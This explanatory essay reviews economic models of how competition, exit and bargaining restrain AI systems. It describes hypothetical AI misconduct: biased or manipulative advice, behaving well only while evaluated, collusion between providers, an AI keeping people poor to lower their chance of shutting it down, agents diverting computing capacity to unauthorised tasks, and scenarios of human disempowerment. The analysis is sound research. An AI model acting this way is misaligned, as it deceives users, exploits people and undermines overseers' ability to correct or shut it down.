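Collina and colleagues also calculate how many models would be enough if each one's errors were independent and averaged zero. The number grows slowly with the complexity of the decision but quickly with the accuracy required. For a choice among 10 actions with 100 possible sets of facts, their formula gives about 530 models for a 95% chance of an ε of 0.1, and about 2,100 for an ε of 0.05. Fewer might be enough in practice, because the formula allows for the worst case and weights every model equally. But in a market with half a dozen leading providers, users can't rely on random errors cancelling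 out. They would need the providers' biases to oppose each other systematically, as the drug companies' do.

A last set of experiments simulated the competition, with up to five or six providers and a small number of possible facts and actions. Each provider began with the rule it would choose if it had the user to itself. The user picked the rule that was best for her, and the other providers took turns proposing rules that were better both for her and for themselves until none could find another. In every case she did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider was enough to bring her a large gain. The guarantee can therefore be cautious, though the simulated providers followed the theory's rules by design.

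### What the theorem assumes

The user has to be able to judge the rules on offer. In the game, she knows how well each model would serve her on average and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. The book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment were not in that position, since few of them noticed that a chatbot was steering them. Collina and colleagues prove a version for a user who talks to every model and sometimes chooses badly, but it needs extra assumptions about how her information overlaps with the models', and its guarantee can require impractically long conversations. With 10 actions and a 5% chance of failure, reducing the error in her estimates to 0.1 would take about 600 trillion rounds under their formulas.

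Providers must also commit to their rules. This is a reasonable assumption at present because the weights of a released model are fixed, but companies update their models, and agents increasingly carry memories between sessions. A model might also behave well while a customer is evaluating it and differently afterwards. *What failure looks like* warns that if people give more influence to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Competition then rewards good behaviour during the trial, which protects the user only if the behaviour lasts.

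The proof considers only providers that change their rules one at a time, so it doesn't cover collusion. Collusion is harder here than in an ordinary price cartel, because when biases exactly offset, at least one provider loses whenever the user gets worse advice than she could. The others would have to compensate that provider, and sometimes they could. Suppose company A gains 0.2 from a sale of its drug, company B gains 0.1 from a sale of its own, and a patient would do better on B's drug by 0.02. Prescribing A's drug instead of B's leaves A 0.18 better off and B only 0.12 worse off. If A pays B 0.15 to stay quiet, both companies gain and the patient gets the wrong drug. A merger could have the same effect.

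For extraction, the most demanding assumption is that the biases offset one another. Suppose that both models gain 0.2 from any prescription, whichever company makes the drug. Half of the doctor's patients need a drug and would get 0.8 from taking it and nothing from going without. The other half would get 0.44 from the drug and 0.5 from going without. If neither model tells her which patients need the drug, she prescribes it to everyone and achieves an average of 0.62. Honest advice would raise this to 0.65, but neither company will offer it, because each unnecessary prescription leaves the patient only 0.06 worse off and earns the company 0.2. The theorem still holds, but ε is now 0.1, so it guarantees only that she is within 0.2 of the best result.

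AI systems that seek money, computing capacity or freedom from supervision resemble these two companies more than the earlier pair. If every available system's goals favor the user handing over more, then so does every weighted average of those goals. Each system may prefer to be the one that receives it, so they might still undercut one another to win her business. But that would be the ordinary competition Hanson had in mind, which this theorem doesn't establish.

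*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things. If providers can give each user a different conversation rule, and their goals meet a similar condition, competition for each user works much as before and everyone does nearly as well as with an aligned model. If each provider must offer the same rule to everybody, as with a model that anyone can download, there can be equilibria in which no user gets any useful information from the models. A provider may withhold information from all its users to prevent a few of them from acting on it in ways it dislikes. Adding one new user can even remove the protection that existing users had. A lone provider could use personalisation to exploit people more easily, but when there are several providers, it lets them compete for each person separately.

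Finally, the argument only works if some rival can give the honest advice. In the first paper, every provider has the same information. In the follow-up, Collina and colleagues allow providers to have different information, and the guarantee covers only what a perfectly aligned provider could achieve with the information they all share. Suppose one company's model can recognise a disease that no other model can, and its full help would be worth 0.9 to the doctor, while the best rival could offer 0.6. The company needs to give her only slightly more than 0.6 to keep her, and it can use the rest of its advantage to promote its own drug. This is the unique agent on Hanson's list. The protection that rivals give a user depends on how good the second-best system is, and it weakens as the best one pulls ahead.

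## What restrains a system that nobody can leave

If one system is far enough ahead of the others, its users may have no rival worth switching to. People may also be physically unable to leave, or rival systems may collude so that switching gains people nothing. A system can still lose by taking too much, because people who keep little of what they produce have little reason to produce it. Economists first analyzed this kind of restraint in human rulers.

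### The bandit who settles down

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country and taxed it heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and had defeated the sizeable army of the bandit White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed the population continually and the bandits soon moved on.

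Olson's explanation was that a bandit who is only passing through has no stake in next year's harvest, so he takes all he can. People then stop producing things that someone might steal, and there is soon little left to take. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out can take a regular share instead. His victims keep the rest, which gives them a reason to plant and build, and he collects more over the years than he could by plundering. Olson called this stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. He compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and not to a wolf. (The comparison is only partly comforting, given what ranchers keep cattle for.)

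Olson and the economist Martin McGuire later turned the idea into a formal model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001) set out again in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*. Output Y falls as the tax rate t rises, and it grows with spending G on things like roads and courts. The autocrat keeps whatever revenue he doesn't spend, so he chooses t and G to maximise:

tY(t, G) − G

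The ruler raises the tax rate until a further increase would shrink output too much for him to gain from it. He receives only a share t of any increase in output, so he spends on roads and courts until the last unit of spending adds 1/t to output. If he takes half of all output, he won't build a road that costs 4 and adds 6, because he would receive only 3, although he and his subjects together would gain 2. He would build it if it added 10, because he would then receive 5.

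An AI system in the same position would keep the power stations running and treat the sick as long as it got back at least as much as it put in. How much it would take from people depends on how strongly they respond.

### What exit is worth to the people who have it

Suppose people produce 100 a year when they keep everything, and 100(1 − t) when a system takes a share t of their output. The system collects 100t(1 − t), which is largest when t is one half. Output is then 50, of which the system gets 25 and people keep 25. If the system took one more percentage point, it would gain about 0.5 from existing output, but output would fall by 1 and the system would lose its share of that, which is also about 0.5.

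Now suppose people can move to a rival that takes 10%. Under the rival they would produce 90 and keep 81. If moving is equivalent to losing 5 a year, it would leave them with 76. When the first system takes a share t, they keep 100(1 − t)², so it can take at most about 12.8% before they leave.

| | Share taken | Output | System collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
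| People can move to the rival | 12.8% | 87.2 | 11.2 | 76 |

Being able to leave is worth 51 a year to these people, but the system loses only about 14 when they can. The other 37 is output that people didn't think worth producing when they would lose half of it. These figures ignore the free time people gain by producing less, so the true gap between the people's gain and the system's loss is somewhat smaller.

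### Thompson's monopolist

Thompson gives a monopolist AI system a similar choice. It can tax people each period, leaving them enough that they keep producing zinc, or it can seize everything now and collect much less later. It holds back under the same condition as a system whose people can flee, δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, except that T is now the tax rather than the amount skimmed. Its later income, s, is low because people produce less, rather than because they flee. Either they expect to lose their output again, or the theft destroyed the tools and health they needed. They also fare worse than people who flee to a rival, since they lose everything in each later period.

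The numbers in the condition can also differ greatly between people who are trapped and people who can leave. In the worked example, trapped people produce 50, expecting to keep half. The system could seize all 50 instead of its usual 25, but people would then produce nothing more for it to take. It therefore needs a discount factor of at least 25/50, or 0.5, to hold back. People who can leave produce 87.2, of which the system normally gets only 11.2. Seizing everything would gain it an extra 76, so it needs a discount factor of at least 76/87.2, or 0.87.

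A system with a factor of 0.7 would thus tax people who can't leave, but it would take everything in the first year from people who can. Those who can leave may still end up with more. They keep 76 a year under the rival for the remaining nine years, or 684 in all, provided they survive the first year, while people who can't leave keep 250 over the full ten years.

Thompson extends the argument to enslavement. He says a patient slave-owner with no regard for its slaves would still give them food, healthcare and education if these raised the value of their work over time, and concludes that self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty. But self-interest protects them only from cruelty that reduces output. If violence makes people work harder, or if injured workers are cheap to replace, self-interest favours violence. The owner also has no selfish reason to feed somebody who is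 too old or ill to work again, unless neglecting her would make others less productive.

### Why promises are hard to believe

Even a ruler who wants his subjects to prosper has trouble persuading them to invest. Suppose a mine would cost 30 to build and add 10 a year to output. A system that takes half of output would collect 5 a year from the mine. But if the system expects to be in charge for only four more years, it would gain 20 by taxing the mine but 30 by seizing it. People who foresee this won't build the mine, and the system will collect nothing from it.

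Olson thought this problem had done great economic damage under autocrats. A ruler who cares only about the next year will seize any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and a ruler with no interest in the future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson saw one advantage in hereditary monarchy, because a king who cares about his heirs takes a longer view. An AI system that expects a like-minded successor also takes a longer view.

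Thompson suggests that a monopolist system might restrict its own power to take in order to encourage investment. It could commit to a fixed tax schedule, a fair procedure before it takes anything, or a firm cap on its share. The system would benefit if the extra output were worth more to it than the freedom it gave up.

It is less clear what would make people believe the commitment. Olson pointed out that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because no judge in the country can overrule him. An AI system might have options that autocrats lacked, such as letting people inspect its code or giving them control of its power supply. But if it were strong enough to reverse these arrangements later, they would make its promises little more credible than an autocrat's.

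### Rulers who want to stay in power

A ruler might also have aims that conflict with making his subjects productive. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Tyler Cowen objected that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power rather than revenue. He added that because a stationary bandit has more to lose than a roving one, such a ruler may resist reforms that would make his subjects freer and richer, fearing that they would overthrow him.

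This matters for AI because a system may take from people partly to stop them from switching it off. Suppose that in the worked example, when the system takes half of output, it and the people each get 25 a year, and people have a 5% chance each year of shutting it down. If it takes 80% instead, it collects only 16 and people keep 4, but their yearly chance of shutting it down falls to 0.5%. For a system with a discount factor of 0.99, taking half is worth about 420 and taking 80% about 1,070, so it keeps people poor. For a system with a factor of 0.5, the values are about 48 and 32, so it takes half.

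Thompson's conclusion that a patient monopolist would leave people reasonably productive therefore holds only if productive people don't threaten the monopolist. That might not be true for a system that is stronger than any rival but not strong enough to ignore people entirely.

### Payment in advance

All these rulers expect to collect something later. In Thompson's last model, a system has no such expectation. Nothing can punish it for stealing, and it gets only one chance to take what people have, perhaps because many systems each have a weak hold over the same people.

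He takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson, whose *Trading with Bandits* (2007) used the reports of about 20 European travellers to study trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from around the Angolan coast to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of firearms to the interior, so they were usually stronger than the villages they visited. They could steal what they wanted, and some did.

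The villagers couldn't prevent this by refusing to deal with thieves. A boycott works when the weaker side can move away, but these villagers rarely travelled far, and a caravan could return at any time. They could, however, control how much they produced. A caravan would take any large stock of ivory, but there was hardly anything to steal if the villagers produced little more than they needed to live.

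Leeson argues that credit made trade possible in these conditions. Traders paid for ivory before the villagers had collected it, when there was none yet to steal. Villagers also demanded tribute from visiting traders, which compensated them for the risk of dealing with armed strangers.

In Thompson's version, people first decide whether to produce a large surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves. If they produce a surplus, the system steals it. If they don't, the system can steal the little they have, ignore them and use its resources elsewhere, or pay them now for zinc they will produce later. Let E be the value to the system of buying the zinc, I the value of ignoring people, and β its discount factor over the time between payment and delivery. It pays in advance when:

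β ≥ I/E

If E is 80 and I is 60, β must be at least 0.75. This is fairly easy to meet when delivery is quick. Even a system with an effective discount factor of only 0.59 a year, like the one that expected replacement, would pay for zinc up to about six months before delivery. But the condition gets harder to meet as the system finds better uses for its resources, and the system won't trade at all once ignoring people is worth as much as buying from them.

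Thompson's model also leaves out the possibility that the system takes back its payment after people deliver the zinc. Traders couldn't recover gin or tobacco that villagers had already consumed, and an AI system couldn't take back a vaccination. But it could take back money or computing capacity, so people would have to be careful about what they accepted.

### Whether people could hold back together

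Thompson presents this as his bleakest case, yet people end up with the same payoff as in honest trade, whereas the patient monopolist taxes them forever. They do better here because the credit model lets them decide together how much to produce before the system acts, while the monopoly model gives them no choices. If people in the monopoly model could also decide this together, they could use the same threat against the monopolist.

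Some of this restraint needs no agreement, because someone who is certain to lose everything beyond her basic needs has no reason to produce more, whatever her neighbours do. But people do need to agree once the system makes them separate offers. Suppose each person could produce zinc worth 8 to the system and would have to be paid more than 1 to make the effort worthwhile. If everyone held out together, they might get a price of 5. If the system approaches them one at a time and needs zinc from only some of them, each will accept slightly more than 1, since otherwise it will buy from someone else.

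Olson's work on collective action gives a reason to expect this in large groups. In a society of a million people, each person bears the whole burden of what she does for the group and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Olson thought that small groups could often overcome this problem, and Leeson's villages were small communities with chiefs who settled disputes. Thompson's argument requires much larger populations to overcome it, against a system that could identify and reward anyone willing to stop cooperating with the others.

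The system might also force people to work, a possibility that Thompson's credit model excludes. In the history behind the model, although slave trading had been illegal in Angola since 1836, Leeson notes that caravans continued to profit from it by selling people to coastal traders and other African communities. A village that stored no ivory still had people whom caravans could seize. Holding back production protects only goods that don't yet exist, and it fails if a stronger party can seize the producers.

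### How prices can discipline an agent

The owners in Pinter's model face a much weaker AI system, but they can't leave it either. Each firm hands computing capacity to an AI agent and can't enforce how the agent uses it. Pinter leaves switching to a competing provider to future research, so any restraint in his basic model has to come from the agent's own goals and from market prices.

The agent has total capacity A. It uses a for useful work and diverts b to its unauthorised task, where its score rises more slowly the more it diverts. Because it also values profit, it stops diverting capacity when one more unit would add as much to its score as it would subtract from its expected profit.

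Prices change this calculation when many agents divert at once:

1. Firms have less useful AI work available, so they want fewer workers at the current wage.
2. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so the wage falls until firms are willing to employ them all.
3. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI work make each remaining unit of useful capacity more profitable.
4. Diverting another unit then costs the agent more profit, so it diverts less than it would have at the old wage.

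Pinter calls this price discipline. In one of his examples, output is proportional to a^0.2 once firms have hired all the workers, where a is the amount of useful work the agents do. If agents divert half their capacity, output falls by about 13%, but the value of one more unit of useful work rises by about 74%. This limits diversion but doesn't eliminate it, and workers bear part of the cost through lower wages.

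A shared risk can undo much of this. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income but does not affect the agents' scores. An agent that expects others to divert a lot therefore expects its firm to lose much of any profit it earns. Useful work then seems less worthwhile, so the agent diverts more too.

The same economy can therefore settle into very different states. In Pinter's illustration, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, agents divert about 3% of capacity in one equilibrium and about 87% in another. A third equilibrium, at about 35%, is unstable because small changes in expectations lead away from it. His formula implies that the chance of disaster is about 14% in the 3% equilibrium and 99% in the 87% equilibrium. The agents have the same goals in both of these equilibria, and the only difference is what they expect one another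 to do.

Owners could respond by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad code. Pinter finds that this reduces diversion, but by less than each owner expects. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable for the agents. Under his conditions, people gain if firms together shift a little spending from additional AI capacity to verification.

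### What language models guessed about the numbers

To gauge plausible magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each gave three sets of answers. With their central figures, Pinter's model always has a single equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and the chance of a common disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%.

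These figures are the opinions of language models, not measurements of diversion. The low figures mostly reflect the models' answers to one question, which asked how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. Adding that risk raised the estimated diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. The models were in effect estimating the misbehaviour of systems like themselves. Some of their more pessimistic scenarios were far worse, with two implying a chance of disaster of about 68% and 83%.

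### One controller for many agents

Pinter's basic model has many small agents, none of which can influence wages or the common risk. He also considers a controller that directs the agents of a share α of all firms, as one AI provider might. Its rule for dividing capacity is:

ψ/(b₀ + b) = m × (γY/a) × [1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ]

The left side is the score it gains by diverting one more unit, where ψ is the weight on the score and b₀ determines how quickly further gains shrink. Outside the square brackets, the right side is the expected profit that a small agent would give up. It depends on the share of income that firms expect to keep after any disaster (m), output (Y), and how strongly output responds to useful AI work (γ). The bracket contains two effects of the controller's size:

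- **Wages.** The term −ℓα, where ℓ is labour's share of output, reflects the fact that useful AI work raises the wages its client firms must pay. A large controller takes this into account and diverts more.
- **Risk.** The last term reflects the damage that diversion does to all its clients by making a disaster more likely. Here e measures how quickly the share of income that firms expect to keep falls as diversion rises. A large controller takes this into account too, and diverts less.

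The risk effect is larger when ea is greater than γℓ/(1 − ℓ). This condition holds at the low-diversion equilibrium in Pinter's illustration, where disasters are likely and severe, so a larger controller would divert less there. It doesn't hold for any of the twelve central assessments. With the first set of answers from Claude, independent agents divert about 2% of capacity. Pinter's formula gives about 5% if ten equal controllers direct all the firms, and about 45% if one controller directs them all.

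The size of that last jump depends on Pinter's assumption that the appeal of further diversion fades slowly, which he didn't ask the language models about. But its direction follows from what the controller values, which in that exercise is only the 40% of output that goes to owners, not the 60% that goes to workers as wages. Olson's autocrat loses when wages fall because he taxes everybody's income, whereas a controller that dominates the whole economy but values only profit gains from keeping wages low.

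This discipline has no effect on an agent that doesn't value profit. Pinter suggests that an agent might value profit because revenue pays for its computing capacity, which is plausible while the agent depends on its owner's budget. If profit no longer matters to it, the agent does best by diverting everything, because each additional unit it diverts raises its score. Falling wages would still make useful work more valuable to the owner, but the agent would have no reason to do any.

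## The view that exit loses its force once AI needs nothing from people

All the restraints described so far work because an AI system would lose something if people left it or stopped producing. Mohseni asks what happens when the system would lose nothing. In his November 2026 model, people bargain with a system that may not care about them at all, and how well they do depends largely on how much the system still needs them.

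### How both sides can accept a deal that leaves one of them poorer

Suppose a town earns 100 a year from a river. A factory opens upstream and plans to divert the water, which would earn the factory 20 a year and cut the town's income to 40. The town offers the factory 30 a year to leave the river alone, and the factory accepts. Both do better than they would without the deal, and nobody has used force. But the town now has 70 a year, down from 100 before the factory came.

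The town would get 40 if bargaining broke down (its disagreement point) and would have 100 if the two had never met (its no-interaction baseline). Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point. But when people hope to prosper alongside AI because each side will need the other, they usually mean that they'll be better off than before AI. Mohseni tests that hope, so he measures every outcome against the no-interaction baseline.

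### How much an uncaring system would leave people

The model divides one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, between people and an AI system. If people get a share x, their wellbeing is:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63.

AI makes people more productive, so they can live as well as before on fewer resources. If it makes their resources five times as productive, they reach 0.63 with a share (Mohseni's x_h) of only 0.2.

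AI independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that the system keeps without human cooperation. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 people add nothing. To get their cooperation, the system has to leave them enough to keep workers, institutions and infrastructure going. Let κ be what it produces per unit of resources when fully productive. The most it will leave people follows in three steps:

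1. Alone, with all the resources, it produces κθ.
2. If it leaves people a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x).
3. If it doesn't care about people, it prefers the second arrangement only when κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

People need more than 0.2 to be better off than before AI, and exchange can give them that only while θ is below 0.8. The system's capability, κ, cancels out of the limit on what it will leave them, because a system that is a thousand times more capable produces a thousand times more both with and without people's help.

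People may also be able to hurt the system if bargaining fails, perhaps by cutting off its electricity. If γ is the fraction of its maximum output that the system would lose, the limit rises to 1 − θ + γ. When θ is 0.9, people who could destroy 15% of the system's maximum output could get up to a quarter of the resources, which would put them above their baseline. However, a system that leaves them that much would be better off if they didn't exist, so it has a reason to remove the threat. The same damage also matters less as the system's output grows. Losing 15 units is 15% of an output of 100 but 0.15% of an output of 10,000.

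### What rivals can add

People may get much less than the limit allows, even if the system can produce nothing without them. Suppose they would lose half their former wellbeing if bargaining failed, and a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working. If the system has nearly all the bargaining power, it will offer them about 0.32, which is half of what they had before AI and little more than they would get without a deal.

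Rivals can correct this. Mohseni considers two or more systems that bid for the cooperation of the whole human population, which can work with only one of them. The winner produces κ(1 − x) and a loser produces κθ. Each system raises its bid until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when x reaches 1 − θ. With resources five times as productive in human hands, the results are:

| AI independence (θ) | Share that rivals bid up to | People's wellbeing (0.63 before AI) |
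|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

At a θ of 0.9, even the strongest competition leaves people with a share of 0.1 and a wellbeing of 0.39. They receive the full value of what they contribute, but that value is too small to restore their old standard of living. Adding more rivals wouldn't change this. Similarly, under Thompson's condition, a system that loses almost no income when people leave holds back only if its discount factor is close to 1.

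Mohseni's first step makes the strong assumption that the system ends up with all the resources if there is no deal. Suppose instead that people could keep 40% of them whatever happened. At a θ of 0.9, the system alone would then produce only 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of its potential, so it would accept a deal that left people up to 46%. In the model's terms, secure ownership of that 40% is a γ of 0.36. The limit of 1 − θ therefore applies to people who own nothing that the system couldn't take, so the security of people's property matters as much as the usefulness of their work.

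### When the system can choose among people

In the competition result, people bargain as a single group. Mohseni also considers a case where the system can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups. These groups undercut each other, like the zinc producers whom a system could approach one at a time, until the group that makes the sale is no better off than if it had sold nothing. This happens however badly the system needs what they supply.

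Mohseni concludes that AI's dependence on people protects only suppliers it can't replace, such as a coalition that jointly controls an input. A system gains from having several groups of people to choose from, just as a person gains from having several systems. In most labour markets both sides compete, so the outcome depends on which side is scarcer, and Mohseni's two results describe the extremes.

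He also computes an example in which 5% of people control the inputs that AI depends on. That group stays above its baseline until θ passes about 0.92, even if the system doesn't care about anyone. By the time θ reaches 0.5, everyone else stays above their baseline only if the system cares about them a great deal. Most of this gap comes from his assumption that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Even so, the example shows why control over chips and data centres might protect the people who hold it without protecting anyone else.

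### Why being cheap to keep may not be enough

In *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) responds to people who think superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could spare that much and give up almost nothing.

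Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. Selling him a biscuit for $77 would work only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't get one more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't make a similar trade for sunlight, because a superintelligence could probably use it to produce more of what it wanted than people could.

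Even if keeping people takes few resources, a system that cares about them only slightly may not leave them their share. In Mohseni's model, how much it must care depends on its goals. If its goals can be satisfied, giving moderate weight to human wellbeing may be enough. If its goals are insatiable, so that each further unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it as it grows more capable, then leaving people their share means giving up more and more of what it values, and the weight it must give to human wellbeing approaches 1. Nobody knows which kind of goals future systems will have, and Mohseni presents insatiable goals as an assumption.

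### How people could lose their leverage gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a superintelligence or a coordinated attempt to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If AI replaces that labour, both sources of influence weaken.

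Their account suggests that exit can also fail when a company loses little if a customer leaves. Coffee sellers try to keep their customers because those customers have money, which most people earn by working. Someone who has lost her income can still walk out of a shop, but the owner has little reason to mind. Similarly, an AI company that got most of its revenue from other AI systems might have little reason to keep ordinary users, even if it had many competitors.

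Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as total output grows.

Governments could prevent the second outcome by taxing AI and giving people an income. Most rich countries already support pensioners, but those countries still rely on the work of other citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by AI profits would have little incentive to represent its people. They describe a plausible direction of change but, unlike Mohseni, give no threshold at which people become worse off.

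### Whether comparative advantage keeps people useful

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect that people will always have something to sell. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. Suppose some amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine, even though the AI is five times better at it.

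Thompson likewise argues that a superior system might prefer to use its processing power to design nanomachines and leave zinc mining to people, in which case it would have a reason to keep them productive.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1, meaning that people add some value. For people to be better off than before AI, the value they add (1 − θ) must exceed the cost of the resources they need (x_h). The system must also be unable to get the same help for less from someone else.

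Smith acknowledges the most important exception. His argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people, such as a shortage of computing power. Suppose a woman can earn 30 a day from her comparative advantage, and the land, food and energy she lives on cost 20. If AI is short of chips, more land and energy would be of little use to it, so her costs stay at 20 and she does well. But if the AI's owners can turn those resources into AI services worth 50, they will bid the price up towards 50. Once it passes 30, she can't afford to live on what she earns, even though she still has a comparative advantage.

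This happened to horses when motor vehicles arrived. Horses could still pull things, but stables took up urban land that people could use more profitably, and caring for the animals took time. The United States lost most of its horses and mules.

Smith thinks people are in a better position because turning energy into computing power is difficult. He notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice the computing power. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith added that governments should limit the land and energy that data centres can use. Such limits would secure part of the world's resources for people, regardless of what their work was worth.

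The argument also assumes that people's skills are fixed. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an extreme scenario in which people stop learning skills because they expect AI to outcompete them, and human productivity collapses as a result. It might then be efficient to replace people even in work where they had a comparative advantage.

### Whether an independent system would leave people alone

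A system that doesn't need people might have no reason to bother them. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024), in a discussion of his post *Consider Granting AIs Freedom*, argued that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm, but harming them also becomes less useful. He compared such people to hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone's goals in a modern economy.

Barnett considered the objection that people might be more like wild animals, which lose their homes when someone clears a forest for reasons unrelated to them. He replied that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements. He also thought AI systems might develop norms against harming weaker agents, since each of them could one day be weaker than its successors.

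The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that norms last in human societies because almost everyone cares about following them. Among systems that didn't care, a norm would need enforcement, and the enforcers might profit from breaking it too. Negotiation could also turn into extortion, with people accepting worse terms each year as they had less to offer. Barnett agreed that extortion was possible but doubted that it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy so much larger.

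Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people lose nothing when bargaining fails if the system can get everything it wants without taking anything they have. In that case, they can give up AI and live as they did before, so exit still protects them, although the threat of it doesn't influence the system. But a system with insatiable goals would want their land and energy, and it could leave them worse off without violence by outbidding them. Even if the economy grows, people may get none of the gains.

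Thompson suggests that people could pay an independent system to stop harming them, as the town paid the factory. He bases this on the economist Ronald Coase's work on bargaining over damage such as pollution, and reasons that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay. But greater harm doesn't make them better able to pay. The town could buy off the factory because it had money that the factory wanted and couldn't seize. In Mohseni's model, people facing a fully independent system that they can't hurt have nothing that it wants and can't seize. Even a successful payment could leave them below their baseline, as it did the town.

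### Whether property rights could hold

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should make peaceful trade more attractive to AI systems by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. In their starting model, people and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

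Legal rights would add many small trades over a long period, which either side would lose by attacking. Suppose trade with people would bring the AI an extra 500 a year starting next year, and its discount factor is 0.9. Those future gains are worth 4,500 today, more than the 2,000 it would gain by attacking now. If people had less to offer and trade brought only 100 a year, the gains would be worth 900, and it would attack.

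This view is essentially Mohseni's objection that the gains from trade disappear as the system becomes independent, so rights that depend on those gains lose their support. In the published version of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". When a reader in an online discussion of the paper asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, one of the pair replied that much would depend on whether people kept an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something.

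Hanson has proposed a version that doesn't require people to keep working. If people and AIs accept the same laws, people could live on income from what they own, as retirees do. This would give them the kind of secure share that raises the limit in Mohseni's model. AIs that owned property might also want reliable courts, which would give them some reason to respect the law. But they could maintain courts for one another and exclude people. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers didn't always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

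Mohseni says that once people have no leverage, something else has to enforce the laws that protect them. That could be another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint within the system itself, which would be a form of alignment. He therefore recommends that people secure commitments while they can still stop AI from becoming independent.

### How independent AI is now

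Much of the evidence about θ comes from software. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, though engineers still had to approve it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

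In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made coding more productive, but output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Human review had become a bottleneck, which suggests that firms couldn't yet replace it without losing something.

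None of these figures measures θ. The fact that 88% of changes involve a person doesn't mean AI would keep only 12% of its productivity without people. An engineer might spend two minutes choosing between two good fixes, and little would be lost without her. Or she might catch one error that would have brought down the whole service. Some approvals may also reflect company policy more than any weakness in the AI.

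AI's dependence on people's physical work is a stronger reason to think that θ is low. People still build and repair data centres, work in chip factories and keep power grids running. If they all stopped, AI systems would eventually fail, however well they could write code. Mohseni names two developments that would end this dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the entire supply chain for computing. He also allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the dependence might never end.

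Whether AI needs people also depends on the period considered. Suppose AI systems could run at 90% of their full productivity for a year after people stopped helping, and then broke down completely. That year would be worth 9% of what continued cooperation would bring to a system with an annual discount factor of 0.9, and 45% to one with a factor of 0.5. A patient system therefore depends more on people than an impatient one with the same abilities.

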